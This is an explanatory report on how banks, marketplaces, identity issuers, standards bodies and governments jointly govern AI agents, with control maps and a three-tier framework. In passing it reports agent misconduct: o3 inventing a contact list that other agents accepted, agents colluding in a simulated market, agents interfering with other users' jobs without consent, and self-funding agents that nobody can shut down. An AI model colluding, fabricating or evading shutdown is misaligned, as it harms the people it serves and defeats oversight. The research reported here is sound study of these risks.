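# How several institutions can jointly govern AI agents, and the risk of fragmentation

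## Why no single institution governs an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in a loop of planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result. If a step goes wrong, the agent can try something else. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, usually does the planning. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and feeds the outcome back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, defines an agent by this loop, so a program that answers one prompt and stops does not qualify.

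Every agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The deploying organisation puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. Often one company is both, but a shopper who uses a technology firm's shopping agent is a principal with limited say over how the agent works.

When an agent operates only within one company, that company can govern it much as it governs its other software. But agents now also buy, negotiate and run software across company and national borders. In those cases, payment networks, identity issuers, AI companies, online platforms, governments and technical standards bodies each have only part of the control.

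### From an internal task to another company's agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to replace its ageing servers. The agent reads the inventory, looks up which machines fail most often and drafts a specification. So far, the company controls nearly everything that matters. It chose the agent, wrote the instructions, owns the databases and keeps the logs. An employee can correct the draft or switch the agent off.

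Then the agent goes to an online marketplace to buy. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent is authorised to spend up to $20,000 and negotiates with a seller's agent over several days. Partway through, someone at the buying company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access-management system. But the agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the new limit allows.

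The buyer made both mistakes itself, and could have undone them if they had affected only its own systems. Here the seller may already have set stock aside, shipped goods or hired subcontractors, so the buyer cannot cancel alone. Its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which runs at human speed. The buyer lost control over its own agent's act when the agent committed to the deal, and it never controlled the seller's agent, whose design and logs it cannot see. In future, the buyer can make its agent ask for confirmation before closing a deal, but only the marketplace can give every buyer a cooling-off period.

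Five layers of control bear on that one purchase:

- Economic access is control over whether an agent can pay and which markets it may enter, and banks, payment networks and marketplaces hold most of it.
- Identity is control over credentials, the signed digital statements that let a seller verify whose agent it is dealing with.
- Interaction protocols are the shared message formats and procedures through which agents find each other, bargain and record a deal.
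- Company controls are the permissions, spending limits, approval steps and monitoring that the deploying organisation and its AI supplier place on the agent.
- Legal authority is the power of governments and courts to decide which deals bind, who pays for harm and what nobody may do.

A governance centre is an institution that can set and enforce rules over some part of what agents do. By late November 2026, several were doing so in online shopping. Amazon had blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its retail site, while Walmart let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). JPMorgan Chase had barred outside agents from logging in to accounts with customers' credentials. From 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms made users responsible for the actions of agents they had authorised (Inc. Russia, 2026). None of these companies needed the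 others' consent, and one shopper's agent could encounter all four policies in a day.

### Where the idea of polycentric governance comes from

American metropolitan areas showed the same pattern in the 1950s. Each contained many municipalities, counties and special districts with overlapping territories. Reformers complained that these many governments together provided too little government, and wanted to merge them into one. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren mockingly called the merged government "Gargantua" and argued that scholars should study the existing arrangement before condemning it. They called it a polycentric political system, one with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

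Vincent Ostrom and colleagues treat whether formally independent centres work as one system as an empirical question to settle case by case. They looked at whether the centres make contracts and run joint ventures, take account of each other when they compete, and can turn to some mechanism for resolving conflicts. Centres with these ties behave consistently and predictably as a whole, while centres without them are only separate authorities in the same territory.

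The examples came from Los Angeles, where Lakewood, which became a city in 1954, and other new cities bought services from the county under contract. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, and a city that disliked the terms could hire another supplier or do the work itself. Water suppliers that pumped from the same underground basins took their disputes to the state courts, whose rulings came to make up much of the region's water policy.

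A central body that controls something everyone needs can also use it to extract concessions on unrelated matters. Los Angeles used its control of the water from its first aqueduct to make neighbouring areas give up their independence and join the city. Others were still independent enough to push back, and opposition grew until no further project could go ahead without consent. A coalition of cities then formed a joint water district to bring in water from the Colorado River.

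The 1961 article accepts that a single metropolitan government, which it calls Gargantua, suits harbours, airports and mass transit. But it argues that a single hierarchy becomes slow and insensitive in small matters, so that residents might wait two or three years for a pavement they are paying for themselves. A polycentric system, by contrast, struggles to serve interests wider than those of any one member.

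Elinor Ostrom had studied California's water industry alongside this work, and in the 1970s she and her colleagues tested the idea by comparing police forces in American cities. They found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas did better when only a few producers ran background services such as radio communication and crime laboratories. Even within policing, the best number of centres depended on the function. She later extended the research to irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, and received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) describes her later account of polycentric governance as an alternative to both central state provision and a pure market.

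These findings offer hypotheses about AI agents more than proof. A police department serves a fixed territory, but an agent can deal with parties in several countries within a minute. A court that takes a year to settle a water dispute would be too slow for many agent transactions. The definition of polycentric governance applies to agents more easily. It means governance by several partly independent centres that take account of one another, with none in overall command. Reid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for agents that meet in the open and voluntarily adopt shared standards. The older, wider sense also includes banks and governments, whose rules an agent's principal cannot simply decline.

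### Two results of dividing authority

Dividing control of an AI agent among several institutions can produce fragmentation or checks and balances, and an organisation chart doesn't show the difference. Fragmentation means that the division leaves gaps, conflicting rules or the option of choosing the laxest institution. With checks and balances, one institution can stop or correct another's error or abuse.

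Smog was the standard example of fragmentation in 1961. Pasadena had severe smog but governed too small an area to control it. A town that forced its own firms to cut pollution put them at a disadvantage against firms in neighbouring towns, so each town used its neighbours' inaction to excuse its own. County districts took over the task, and the state of California stepped in when even the counties proved too small. A marketplace that requires strict proof of identity from every agent is similarly tempted to relax that requirement if its sellers can move to a marketplace without it.

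If the payment network held the money for the server purchase until the buyer's company confirmed its current limit, one centre would catch another's error. But the network might assume that the company had already checked, the company might count on a cooling-off period, and the marketplace might treat any agent's acceptance as final. Three institutions with the power to stop the purchase would then let it through. The two cases have the same number of centres but differ in whether each one knows what the others have done and has a duty to act on it.

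In the model that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues study, members who find that a centre is exploiting them can join a rival or start their own, and the threat of departure restrains the people in charge. But a careless operator can use the same freedom to choose the centre that scrutinises it least.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks AI agents' purchases at online shops whose orders Forter screens for fraud. In the week of 23 November 2026, only 20% of those purchases went through a commerce protocol, a standard way for an agent and a shop to exchange order and payment details. A safeguard built only into these protocols would have missed the other 80%. Card issuers and the shops' own fraud checks could still have caught a bad order, which is the best practical argument for having more than one centre of governance.

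### Four practices that become harder across boundaries

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that become harder when several agents interact, and harder still when the agents belong to different organisations.

Attribution means establishing which agent and which principal caused an outcome. Inside one company, this mostly requires good records. When two companies' agents deal with each other, each company keeps its own log, and investigators cannot combine the logs unless the companies have agreed on a common way to identify agents and record events. Cryptographic signatures help by committing a company to its version of events, but they do not prove that the events took place. There are also failures that no single agent or principal caused, because they arise from how the agents interact.

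The server purchase was a failure of authorisation, which means ensuring that every agent acts within a mandate from its principal. The company had withdrawn part of the agent's permission, but the change did not reach the agent in time. Delegation makes authorisation harder, because an agent that hands work to other agents must pass on no more authority than the work needs. Two agents may also follow their instructions correctly and still commit their principals to different deals if their companies' systems define "deadline" or "authorise payment" differently.

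Oversight means that people can see what agents are doing, understand it and step in. Agents already act faster than people can review. When agents from different organisations interact, a company may also watch its own agent closely and still miss a harmful pattern that the agent contributes to. Pricing software is a real example, although the programs did not use language models. In a study of German petrol stations cited by Reid and colleagues, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted algorithmic pricing. The programs had no way to communicate with each other, and a seller that inspected only its own program would have seen it responding sensibly to nearby prices.

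Finally, evaluation means checking whether a system is fit for its purpose, before launch and throughout its use. A company cannot bring other companies' agents into its own laboratory to test them. It can build stand-ins, but the results are only as reliable as its guesses about how those companies build their agents. Joint tests would be more realistic, but they require the other companies to take part.

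How much of this a company can fix alone depends on whether the agents that interact share an owner, operate under an agreement among several organisations, or have neither.

### Agents at work in 2026

Most companies have stayed on the safer side of these boundaries. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found two dominant patterns. Internal agents help staff write code, do research or manage calendars, and a person or an automatic test can check the output. Customer-facing agents do narrow tasks, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Companies rarely connected agents to each other deliberately, and in many customer-facing systems only one agent was active at a time. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms, so they suggest general patterns in the market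 but don't measure how common they are.

Payments have moved faster. In January 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia for holders of certain Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. It lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank see that an agent made the purchase. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that in November OpenAI introduced a wallet that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

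Orders placed through AI agents have grown steeply since the middle of the year, but from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many between 26 and 30 November as in the previous year's peak season. Enter.co's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that shoppers placed about $20 million of orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday through agents using Link, the digital wallet of the payment company Stripe. Over the same days of 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, about two thousand times as much. Link carries only part of Stripe's agent business, but the consultancy Bain also estimated a small share for agents worldwide, at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

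Low trust and poor performance both limit how much people buy through AI agents. Only 8% of consumers in a survey by the fraud-prevention company Accertify had let an agent make a purchase for them, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, and Wahba reports that 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. When an agent buys the wrong television, the shopper, the shop, the bank and the agent's maker have to work out who pays for the mistake.

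Sellers encounter these agents whether or not they have deployed any of their own. Coin-Turk reports that Accertify found agents had placed orders at 55% of the retailers it examined around Black Friday, though they made well under 1% of all purchases. Muse alone passed 10 million active users in November. A company usually has to satisfy its own risk and compliance staff before deploying an agent, but a consumer can approve one alone, in a minute, and use it at any shop that allows it.

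## Mapping which institution controls each layer of agent activity

A shop can refuse an order from an AI agent, but only other institutions can lower the agent's spending limit or withdraw its credential, and they act at different speeds. Anyone who designs or evaluates joint governance therefore needs to know which institution holds each power. A map works best when it covers one kind of transaction, because buying a coat involves different institutions from editing a company's software.

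### How to draw the map

The map is a table. Its rows are the five layers of control: economic access, identity, interaction protocols, company controls and legal authority. Its columns are six powers that an institution can have over an agent:

- To admit an agent is to let it take part, for example by issuing it a credential or accepting its orders.
- To see is to observe what the agent does, live or in records.
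- To limit an agent is to cap its spending, narrow its permissions or require a person's approval.
- To stop an agent is to halt a task or block further ones.
- To reverse an action is to undo its effects, for example with a refund.
- To punish is to ban the agent or impose a cost on the person or company responsible.

Each cell shows who holds the power and how long they need to use it once they know of a problem. The "see" column affects all the others, because nobody can react to something they haven't noticed. A bank may be able to block a card in a second, but if it learns of a wrong payment only when the customer complains a month later, its response takes a month in practice.

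An institution belongs in a cell only if it can act without anyone else's consent. A merchant that has to ask a bank to block a card cannot block it itself. If no institution qualifies, the entry is "nobody".

### A purchase from another country

Suppose a shopper in Ireland asks an agent to buy a winter coat from a merchant in Canada. An AI company runs the agent, a separate issuer provides the agent's credential, and the shopper pays with a card from an Irish bank. The shopper has set a limit of €200 per order. The agent mistakenly places two orders of €180 each, and both go through.

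The filled cells below illustrate the method. The real holders and times would depend on the contracts, the payment method and the countries involved.

| Layer | Admit | See | Limit | Stop | Reverse | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic access | Merchant and bank: seconds | Merchant and bank: seconds | Bank: seconds | Bank, before payment: seconds. Merchant, before dispatch: hours | Merchant, by refund: days. Bank, by card dispute: weeks | Merchant, by banning the agent: hours |
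| Identity | Credential issuer: minutes | Credential issuer, only when someone checks the credential: seconds | Credential issuer: minutes | Credential issuer, by revocation: minutes | Nobody | Credential issuer, by refusing a new credential: days |
| Interaction protocols | Merchant and AI company, by supporting the same protocol: weeks | Merchant and AI company, each in its own log: seconds | Standards body, in a new version: months | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
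| Company controls | AI company: minutes | AI company: seconds | Shopper and AI company: seconds | Shopper or AI company: seconds | Nobody | AI company, by closing the account: hours |
| Legal authority | Nobody | Regulators in each country, on request: weeks | Lawmakers in each country: years | Courts in each country: weeks | Courts in each country: months | Regulators and courts in each country: years |

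How serious a gap an empty cell is depends on the rest of its column. The credential issuer cannot undo the second order, but that matters little if the merchant will refund it. Speed is a larger problem, because even the fastest party in the "reverse" column needs days to undo a mistake the agent made in seconds. The shopper therefore has to rely on the "limit" and "stop" columns. A daily cap in addition to the per-order cap would have blocked the second coat.

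A full cell can also hide a gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can prove that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. In this example, a court could confirm that the agent's credential was valid for both orders and still have to decide whether the shopper or the AI company should pay for the extra coat.

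Different rules from two holders may conflict, but the mapper should mark a conflict only where nobody can satisfy both. If the bank caps a purchase at €500 and the AI company caps it at €200, the agent can obey both by spending no more than €200. But if Irish law gave the shopper a right to return the coat and Canadian law did not, someone would have to decide which country's law applies, because the merchant either owes a refund or doesn't.

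Power is concentrated when one institution appears in many rows. The AI company appears in two, but it would appear in four if it also issued the credential and ran the shopper's digital wallet. It could then respond faster to a mistake, but an error in its own records might pass every check. Google already appears in two rows because it launched a shopping protocol in January 2026 and also runs Gemini, an assistant that can buy through that protocol.

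### Mapping by function: the IMF's three layers

The shopping protocol is one of many that Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, review for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Their April note divides an agent's payment into three layers by function:

1. In the intent layer, the agent turns a goal, such as buying the latest book on a subject at the best price, into a structured request. The language model behind the agent works with probabilities, so the same goal can lead to different requests.
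2. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules compare the request with a signed mandate that sets out what the agent may do. Fraud and sanctions checks also apply here. A request that fails goes no further, unless the agent can revise it.
3. In the settlement layer, the payment system moves the money exactly as authorised and makes the transfer final.

Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle, not a description of every existing payment system. The principle clarifies where an unpredictable model should stop making decisions. It would not have prevented the second coat, because each order fell within the mandate and fixed rules carry out a mandate even when it is badly written.

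The authorisation layer combines the work of banks, wallet providers, credential issuers and compliance teams, so the reader could not see a conflict between two of them. The layers also end at settlement, so they omit the merchant's power to give a refund.

Davidovic and Tourpe list who causes each risk and who bears the harm in a separate table, since the six powers don't cover this. For example, if many agents use similar models, they may send payments at the same moment. The agents' makers and users cause the congestion, but it strains payment systems and makes other people's payments fail. A column showing who bears each harm would make the map more useful, especially where the institution that could prevent a harm has little to lose from it.

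A map of which institution controls each layer would often be hard to fill in. Under most payment law, for example, banks are expected to trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder, but an agent may act under a broad mandate without a separate instruction for each purchase. If the agent invents a detail and sends money to the wrong place, existing rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorised use from the user's negligence.

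For the "stop" column, Davidovic and Tourpe recommend several kill switches at different points in the payment system, because a single switch could fail, or an attacker could use it to shut down legitimate payments. They also prefer graduated responses that contain a problem locally. But waiting for a person's approval can do harm, because a late payment may leave another firm short of cash.

### Mapping by legal function: five layers of infrastructure

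*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its five layers on what a legal system needs to work. The layers are lasting identities for agents, machine-readable rules, dispute resolution, market measures such as audits and insurance, and ways to carry mandates and rulings between platforms.

This division is most useful for identifying weak punishments. A merchant's ban has little effect if the agent's operator can discard the banned identity and keep the agent's money and learned abilities under a new one. Chaffer and colleagues propose credentials that an agent cannot transfer, so that its history stays with it. But the operator could still register a new agent unless the issuer also ties each credential to a person or company.

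Their dispute layer also separates imposing a penalty from judging whether someone deserves it, which the "punish" column combines. Chaffer and colleagues describe an early test by Kleros, an online arbitration service. Users submitted pictures of dogs to a list, and Kleros offered a reward to anyone who got a picture that clearly showed a cat onto it. One user got in a picture of a white cat in snow. Kleros argued that the cat was not clear enough, and the jurors agreed.

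The software could hold the reward and carry out the decision, but people had to decide what "clearly" meant. Chaffer and colleagues present the case as a success for rules that people can contest. However, Kleros was a party to a dispute on its own platform, which was an obvious weakness. For each "punish" cell, the mapper should therefore ask whether the institution that imposes the penalty also hears the appeal.

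The five layers describe what someone ought to build, but a merchant or regulator cannot learn from them which institution holds each power today or how quickly it could use that power.

### Mapping by institution: sixteen cells

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) maps institutions in more detail, using a scheme from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Parsons argued that every viable society must obtain resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into the same four again, which gives sixteen institutions, including a legislature, a judiciary and a body that certifies agents' skills.

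Ruan then asks whether each institution has infrastructure, actively does its job, coordinates with the other institutions, and rests on written principles. These four yes-or-no questions give 64 functions to look for.

Ruan looked for the 64 functions around OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with an estimated two million monthly users in March 2026. The survey covered its registry of add-ons, the wallets and marketplaces its agents use, and Moltbook, a social network for agents. Only 12 of the functions were present. Nine institutions had infrastructure and three of those actively did their job, but none formally coordinated with the others or was based on written principles.

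The weakest area was the preservation of values, with one function out of sixteen. There was also no judiciary. OpenClaw's registry could scan add-ons and hide malicious ones, but Ruan found no appeals process. When a data breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million of the agents' access tokens, the people behind those agents had no formal way to seek a remedy.

The pattern is more reliable than the 19% total, which falls to 17% under stricter scoring and rises to 30% under more generous scoring. The preservation of values comes last each time. Ruan counted only publicly documented mechanisms and gave no credit for partly built ones. The finding on coordination also excludes informal cooperation, such as one developer working on two projects. Two researchers scored the functions independently and mostly agreed, which suggests that they applied the grid consistently. Their agreement does not prove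 that a theory of human societies fits software agents. Ruan treats the requirement for all sixteen institutions as a design recommendation.

Ruan's scoring rule would improve any map of institutional control. Under the rule, a function counts only if it has a specific governance purpose, a documented case of use, and either dedicated infrastructure or a published specification. A bank's kill switch, for example, would not go in the "stop" column until a use of it had been documented.

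This grid shows ownership and speed less clearly. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, which put the main meeting place for these agents under one company. Ruan discusses the purchase as a concentration of power, but it does not affect the score, because Moltbook gets its point for giving agents somewhere to interact, whoever owns it.

Ruan also warns that filling one gap can make another worse. If a registry gains the power to expel agents before anyone can hear appeals, it may exclude honest users. A designer should therefore fill the "punish" and "reverse" cells together.

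*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes NetX, a system that divides law-making, execution and judgment among separate branches, as a democratic constitution does. The branches are connected by a central smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a record that many computers maintain jointly). Anyone who could amend that contract would have power over all three branches. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which has an interest in the conclusion that agents need new institutions.

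### When nobody is within reach

All these maps assume that someone can act on the agent, or could build an institution to do so. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) examines decentralised AI, where this assumption may be false. Decentralised AI spreads the parts of an AI system across many computers and owners, often using a blockchain. The paper distinguishes six layers, each of which can range from having an identifiable operator to having none.

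| Layer | Someone is within reach | Nobody is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A company offers the model only through its own service | Strangers copy and alter a model that anyone can download |
| Training | A company trains the model in its own data centre | Many unrelated computers train it together over the internet |
| Computing | A cloud provider runs the agent | An open market finds computers for the agent, with hardware that hides its work from their administrators |
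| Surrounding software | A platform sets the agent's tools and instructions | The agent alters its own settings |
| Identity | A verified person or company operates the agent | Nobody can trace an operator |
| Ownership | One person or company can switch the agent off | Nobody can override the agent |

A system can escape control without being in the right-hand column for every layer. Hu and Rong argue that partial decentralisation in several layers can be enough, because no single point of intervention is then sufficient to control the system.

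They identify two separate failures. In an accountability gap, regulators cannot find anyone to hold responsible. In an incapacitation gap, they can find someone, but that person cannot change or stop the system. On the map of powers, the first gap appears as "nobody" in the "punish" column and the second as "nobody" in the "stop" column.

Tornado Cash, their main example of an incapacitation gap, is a set of smart contracts rather than an AI system. It pools cryptocurrency from many users to hide who paid whom. In 2024 a court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept running.

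Spore.fun applies the same idea to AI agents. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency, pays for its own computing and creates a new agent when the market value of its currency passes a threshold. Hu and Rong report five generations of these agents. They say that even the people who launched the project cannot inspect the agents' processes, seize their money or shut them down.

#### The argument for control through infrastructure

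Laws, licences and fines work by telling someone what to do. Hu and Rong argue that these tools fail if there is nobody to tell, or if that person cannot make the system comply. But a crash barrier works whatever the driver knows or intends. They conclude that control over decentralised AI has to be part of the infrastructure that agents need to act.

Two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain show how software can block a forbidden step, so that nobody has to find and punish the agent afterwards. ERC-8004 sets up registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation, and an agent that does not register cannot build a reputation or appear in searches there. ERC-8183 holds the payment for a job until an evaluator confirms the work.

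Reid and colleagues reach a compatible view of open environments, where no central authority governs the agents. The only rules common to every agent there are those the public infrastructure enforces.

#### How well the argument holds

Hu and Rong treat either gap as enough to defeat ordinary regulation, but the Tornado Cash case supports this only in part. Nobody could stop the contracts, yet studies that Hu and Rong cite found that sanctions sharply reduced the volume of transactions because intermediaries complied.

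Spore.fun's agents similarly depend on outsiders to buy their currencies and supply their computing. A shopping agent would need even more help, because somebody has to accept its money and post the coat. The Canadian merchant could refuse agents with no accountable principal. So the economic access row can still contain effective powers when the identity and company rows are empty.

The argument is stronger for an agent that deals only in cryptocurrency or publishes text from a home computer. Such agents are becoming more plausible. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report in which Anthropic's researchers warned that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Merchants and banks would have little control over an agent that never used them, but neither would a blockchain registry.

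Hu and Rong acknowledge that neither standard is in wide use and that agents could move to a more permissive blockchain. They answer that regulators would have to reach only the people who build the infrastructure, who are fewer and easier to find than the agents' operators. This argument is more convincing for specialised hardware than for blockchain software, which people can copy and relaunch under different rules. Governments would also still matter, since somebody has to persuade or compel the builders to include the controls.

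Even if they do, infrastructure cannot supply every missing power. ERC-8183 can withhold a payment, but it cannot recover money that has already left the contract. Neither standard requires a human principal to identify themselves, so someone the agent harms may have nobody to claim compensation from. The evaluator may also misjudge whether the work was good enough, which is the same problem as in the example of the cat in the snow.

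The people who build these controls would also gain considerable power. Blockchain rules are hard to change, which protects them from tampering but can also make mistakes hard to correct. Hu and Rong therefore want the rules to have a legitimate source of authority, to be publicly visible and open to challenge, and to prevent any group from dominating the others. They concede that no existing proposal meets all these conditions. Anyone mapping a decentralised system should list the infrastructure's developers as holders of power and ask the same six questions about them, starting with who could reverse their decisions.

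## Choosing between singular, federated and open governance

A company deploying an agent has to choose which governance arrangement to enter, because an agent that interacts only with its owner's other agents needs different safeguards from one that negotiates with unknown parties. In August 2026, the Australian government published Reid and colleagues' framework for making this choice. It builds on the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), which covered several agents in a single environment, and extends it to agents that interact across organisations.

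The framework's three tiers differ in the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. To determine which tier applies, a company takes the two agents that have the least in common and checks which rules both must follow and who can enforce those rules.

| Tier | Common governance | Basis of trust | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Provenance: the organisation knows where each agent came from | The deploying organisation |
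| Federated | Several organisations follow a common agreement and use shared infrastructure | Mediation: the agreement, or the body that runs it, vouches for the members | Each organisation for its own agents, and the federation for what passes between them |
| Open | No authority binds all the agents | Verification of particular claims, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary groups for public infrastructure |

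An agent's governance tier depends on where a company deploys it, not on how capable it is. A simple agent that answers emails from strangers belongs in the open tier, while a far more capable one that repairs software on an internal network may come under singular governance. Each wider tier adds new failures to those of the narrower ones, so an agent on the open web can still have every problem that occurs inside a single company.

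### Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent

Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has trialled agents that detect unplanned network outages and move critical applications to healthy hardware. An organisation in this position trusts its agents because it chose them and set their tasks. It can test them together, change their permissions and shut them all down without asking anyone.

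A deployment stays in this tier even when an outside vendor runs the model, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and the vendor as joint deployers of one agent. This keeps the framework simple but hides the company's dependence on the vendor, which could change or withdraw the model.

Complete control does not prevent failures between agents. The Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* compares interacting agents to a team of people, whose behaviour you cannot predict by examining each member alone. In a study cited by Reid and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination, such as an agent withholding information or not asking for clarification.

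Agents can also come to accept each other's errors as fact. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

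Reid and colleagues suggest using a mix of models, because agents built on the same model tend to share its blind spots. But different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the AI Village, the error spread even though the agents used models from several companies.

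Another control is the structured handoff, in which agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. A company can also check the final result against the original request, and record who created each shared file and on what evidence. Such a record would have exposed the empty contact list. Under singular governance, one organisation can impose all these controls.

### Federated governance: an agreement and shared infrastructure

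A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Reid and colleagues use this example to explain the federated tier, in which each member governs its own agents and common rules cover interactions between them. A member can be any unit with its own authority, so two divisions of one company may also need a federation.

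Every federation has an agreement and shared infrastructure. The agreement sets out what the members promise, including how their agents may behave, who pays for damage and how to settle disputes. The infrastructure is the technology the agents work through, such as message formats, identity registries and monitoring systems. For example, the agreement might limit how many requests each member's agents may send, while the infrastructure counts the requests and blocks any above the limit.

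Rules may achieve little if nothing enforces them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this with language-model agents that ran two competing firms in a simulated market. The firms chose how much of several products to make and could raise profits by dividing the products between them instead of competing. The agents played under three conditions: no governance, a ban on collusion in their instructions, and software that checked the public market results and applied penalties from a published list.

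Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without governance and 5.6% of those with enforced penalties (90 runs per condition). The written ban brought no reliable improvement, but it was only text that the agents read. A real agreement also binds the companies behind the agents, which may be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit or expulsion even if their agents are not. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on instructions to agents than against contracts between companies.

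### Who sets the rules, and whether interests align

Reid and colleagues classify federations by whether the participants agree on the rules among themselves or a mediator sets them, and by whether the participants' interests align.

| | Interests align | Interests diverge |
|---|---|---|
| The participants set the rules | Contributors' coding agents work on the shared code of OpenClaw | A retailer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement |
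| A mediator sets the rules | A trusted customer's agent uses a business's service agent under the business's terms | Sellers' pricing agents compete on Amazon's marketplace |

The OpenClaw project is already a working federation, because its contributors use agents to write much of the code under a common licence and the maintainers review it. Negotiation between companies is less advanced. Agents from the company Pactum bargain with suppliers for Walmart, but people still represent the suppliers.

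When members' interests align, most failures between them are misunderstandings, and a shared vocabulary and joint tests can prevent many of these. If their interests diverge, an agent may harm the group by doing exactly what its principal asked. For example, it might behave honestly in many small deals to build trust and then cheat in a large one.

Agents can also exhaust a resource they all need. In GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language models managed a shared resource such as a fishery or pasture. With neutral instructions, they usually depleted it quickly, although they could have sustained it. A member company that tells its agent to hold back will lose out to members that don't, so the federation has to set and enforce quotas.

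The choice of rule-maker affects how quickly a federation can respond and whom its rules favour. Members that write their own rules have to agree on each change. A marketplace can change its terms alone, but it has its own interests. Reid and colleagues treat a platform that introduces its own agents as just another participant, which understates the problem because ordinary participants cannot rewrite the rules.

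Agents sometimes cause trouble by all reacting the same way, even when nothing is scarce and none of them acts in bad faith. If an energy company cuts its price slightly, thousands of shopping agents might switch to it at once. If the company then raises its price in response to the surge, they might all leave for another supplier.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and agents chose between roads after the same advance warning. After the warning, the main group of agents persistently avoided the less-crowded road, which left everyone worse off. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. Agents from two other model families also shifted towards avoiding that road, though less completely.

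The operator of the shared infrastructure could detect such a pattern across all the agents. It could then require a delay before each agent's decision takes effect, or pause trading when too many agents move together.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

The members of a group could also share a single agent instead of each bringing their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in simulations where users competed for a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a place in a software release. In all four settings, the group got better results with one shared agent than with a separate agent for each user. With the computing budget, for example, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they could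 not.

As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often interfered with other users instead, cancelling or shrinking their jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a federation can have high total output even when it treats some members badly.

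A single agent for everyone has to see every user's request, which competing companies would rarely accept. Paliskara and colleagues found that, in the budget setting, a lead agent that could only give advice improved the results of Claude teams of every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent.

More communication did not always improve results. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents successfully booked urgent patients more often when they could not message each other, perhaps because they could still read shared notes. Stricter instructions about same-day bookings raised the success rate of the team that could message from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The best remedy differed between settings, so a federation should test its rules on the task its agents will do.

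These simulated users belonged to the same laboratory, clinic or group of travellers. Rival companies might have stronger reasons to ignore an adviser, and a federation of rivals would probably need rules that its infrastructure can enforce.

### Open environments: restrict the agent or join shared standards

OpenClaw agents can check in for flights, deal with customer-service systems and manage personal accounts on the open web, without a list of safe counterparties. Since nobody vouches for the other side, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents treat every counterparty as a possible attacker, however cooperative it seems at first. An agent can verify particular claims if the other side uses a compatible standard, but otherwise it has no sound basis for trust.

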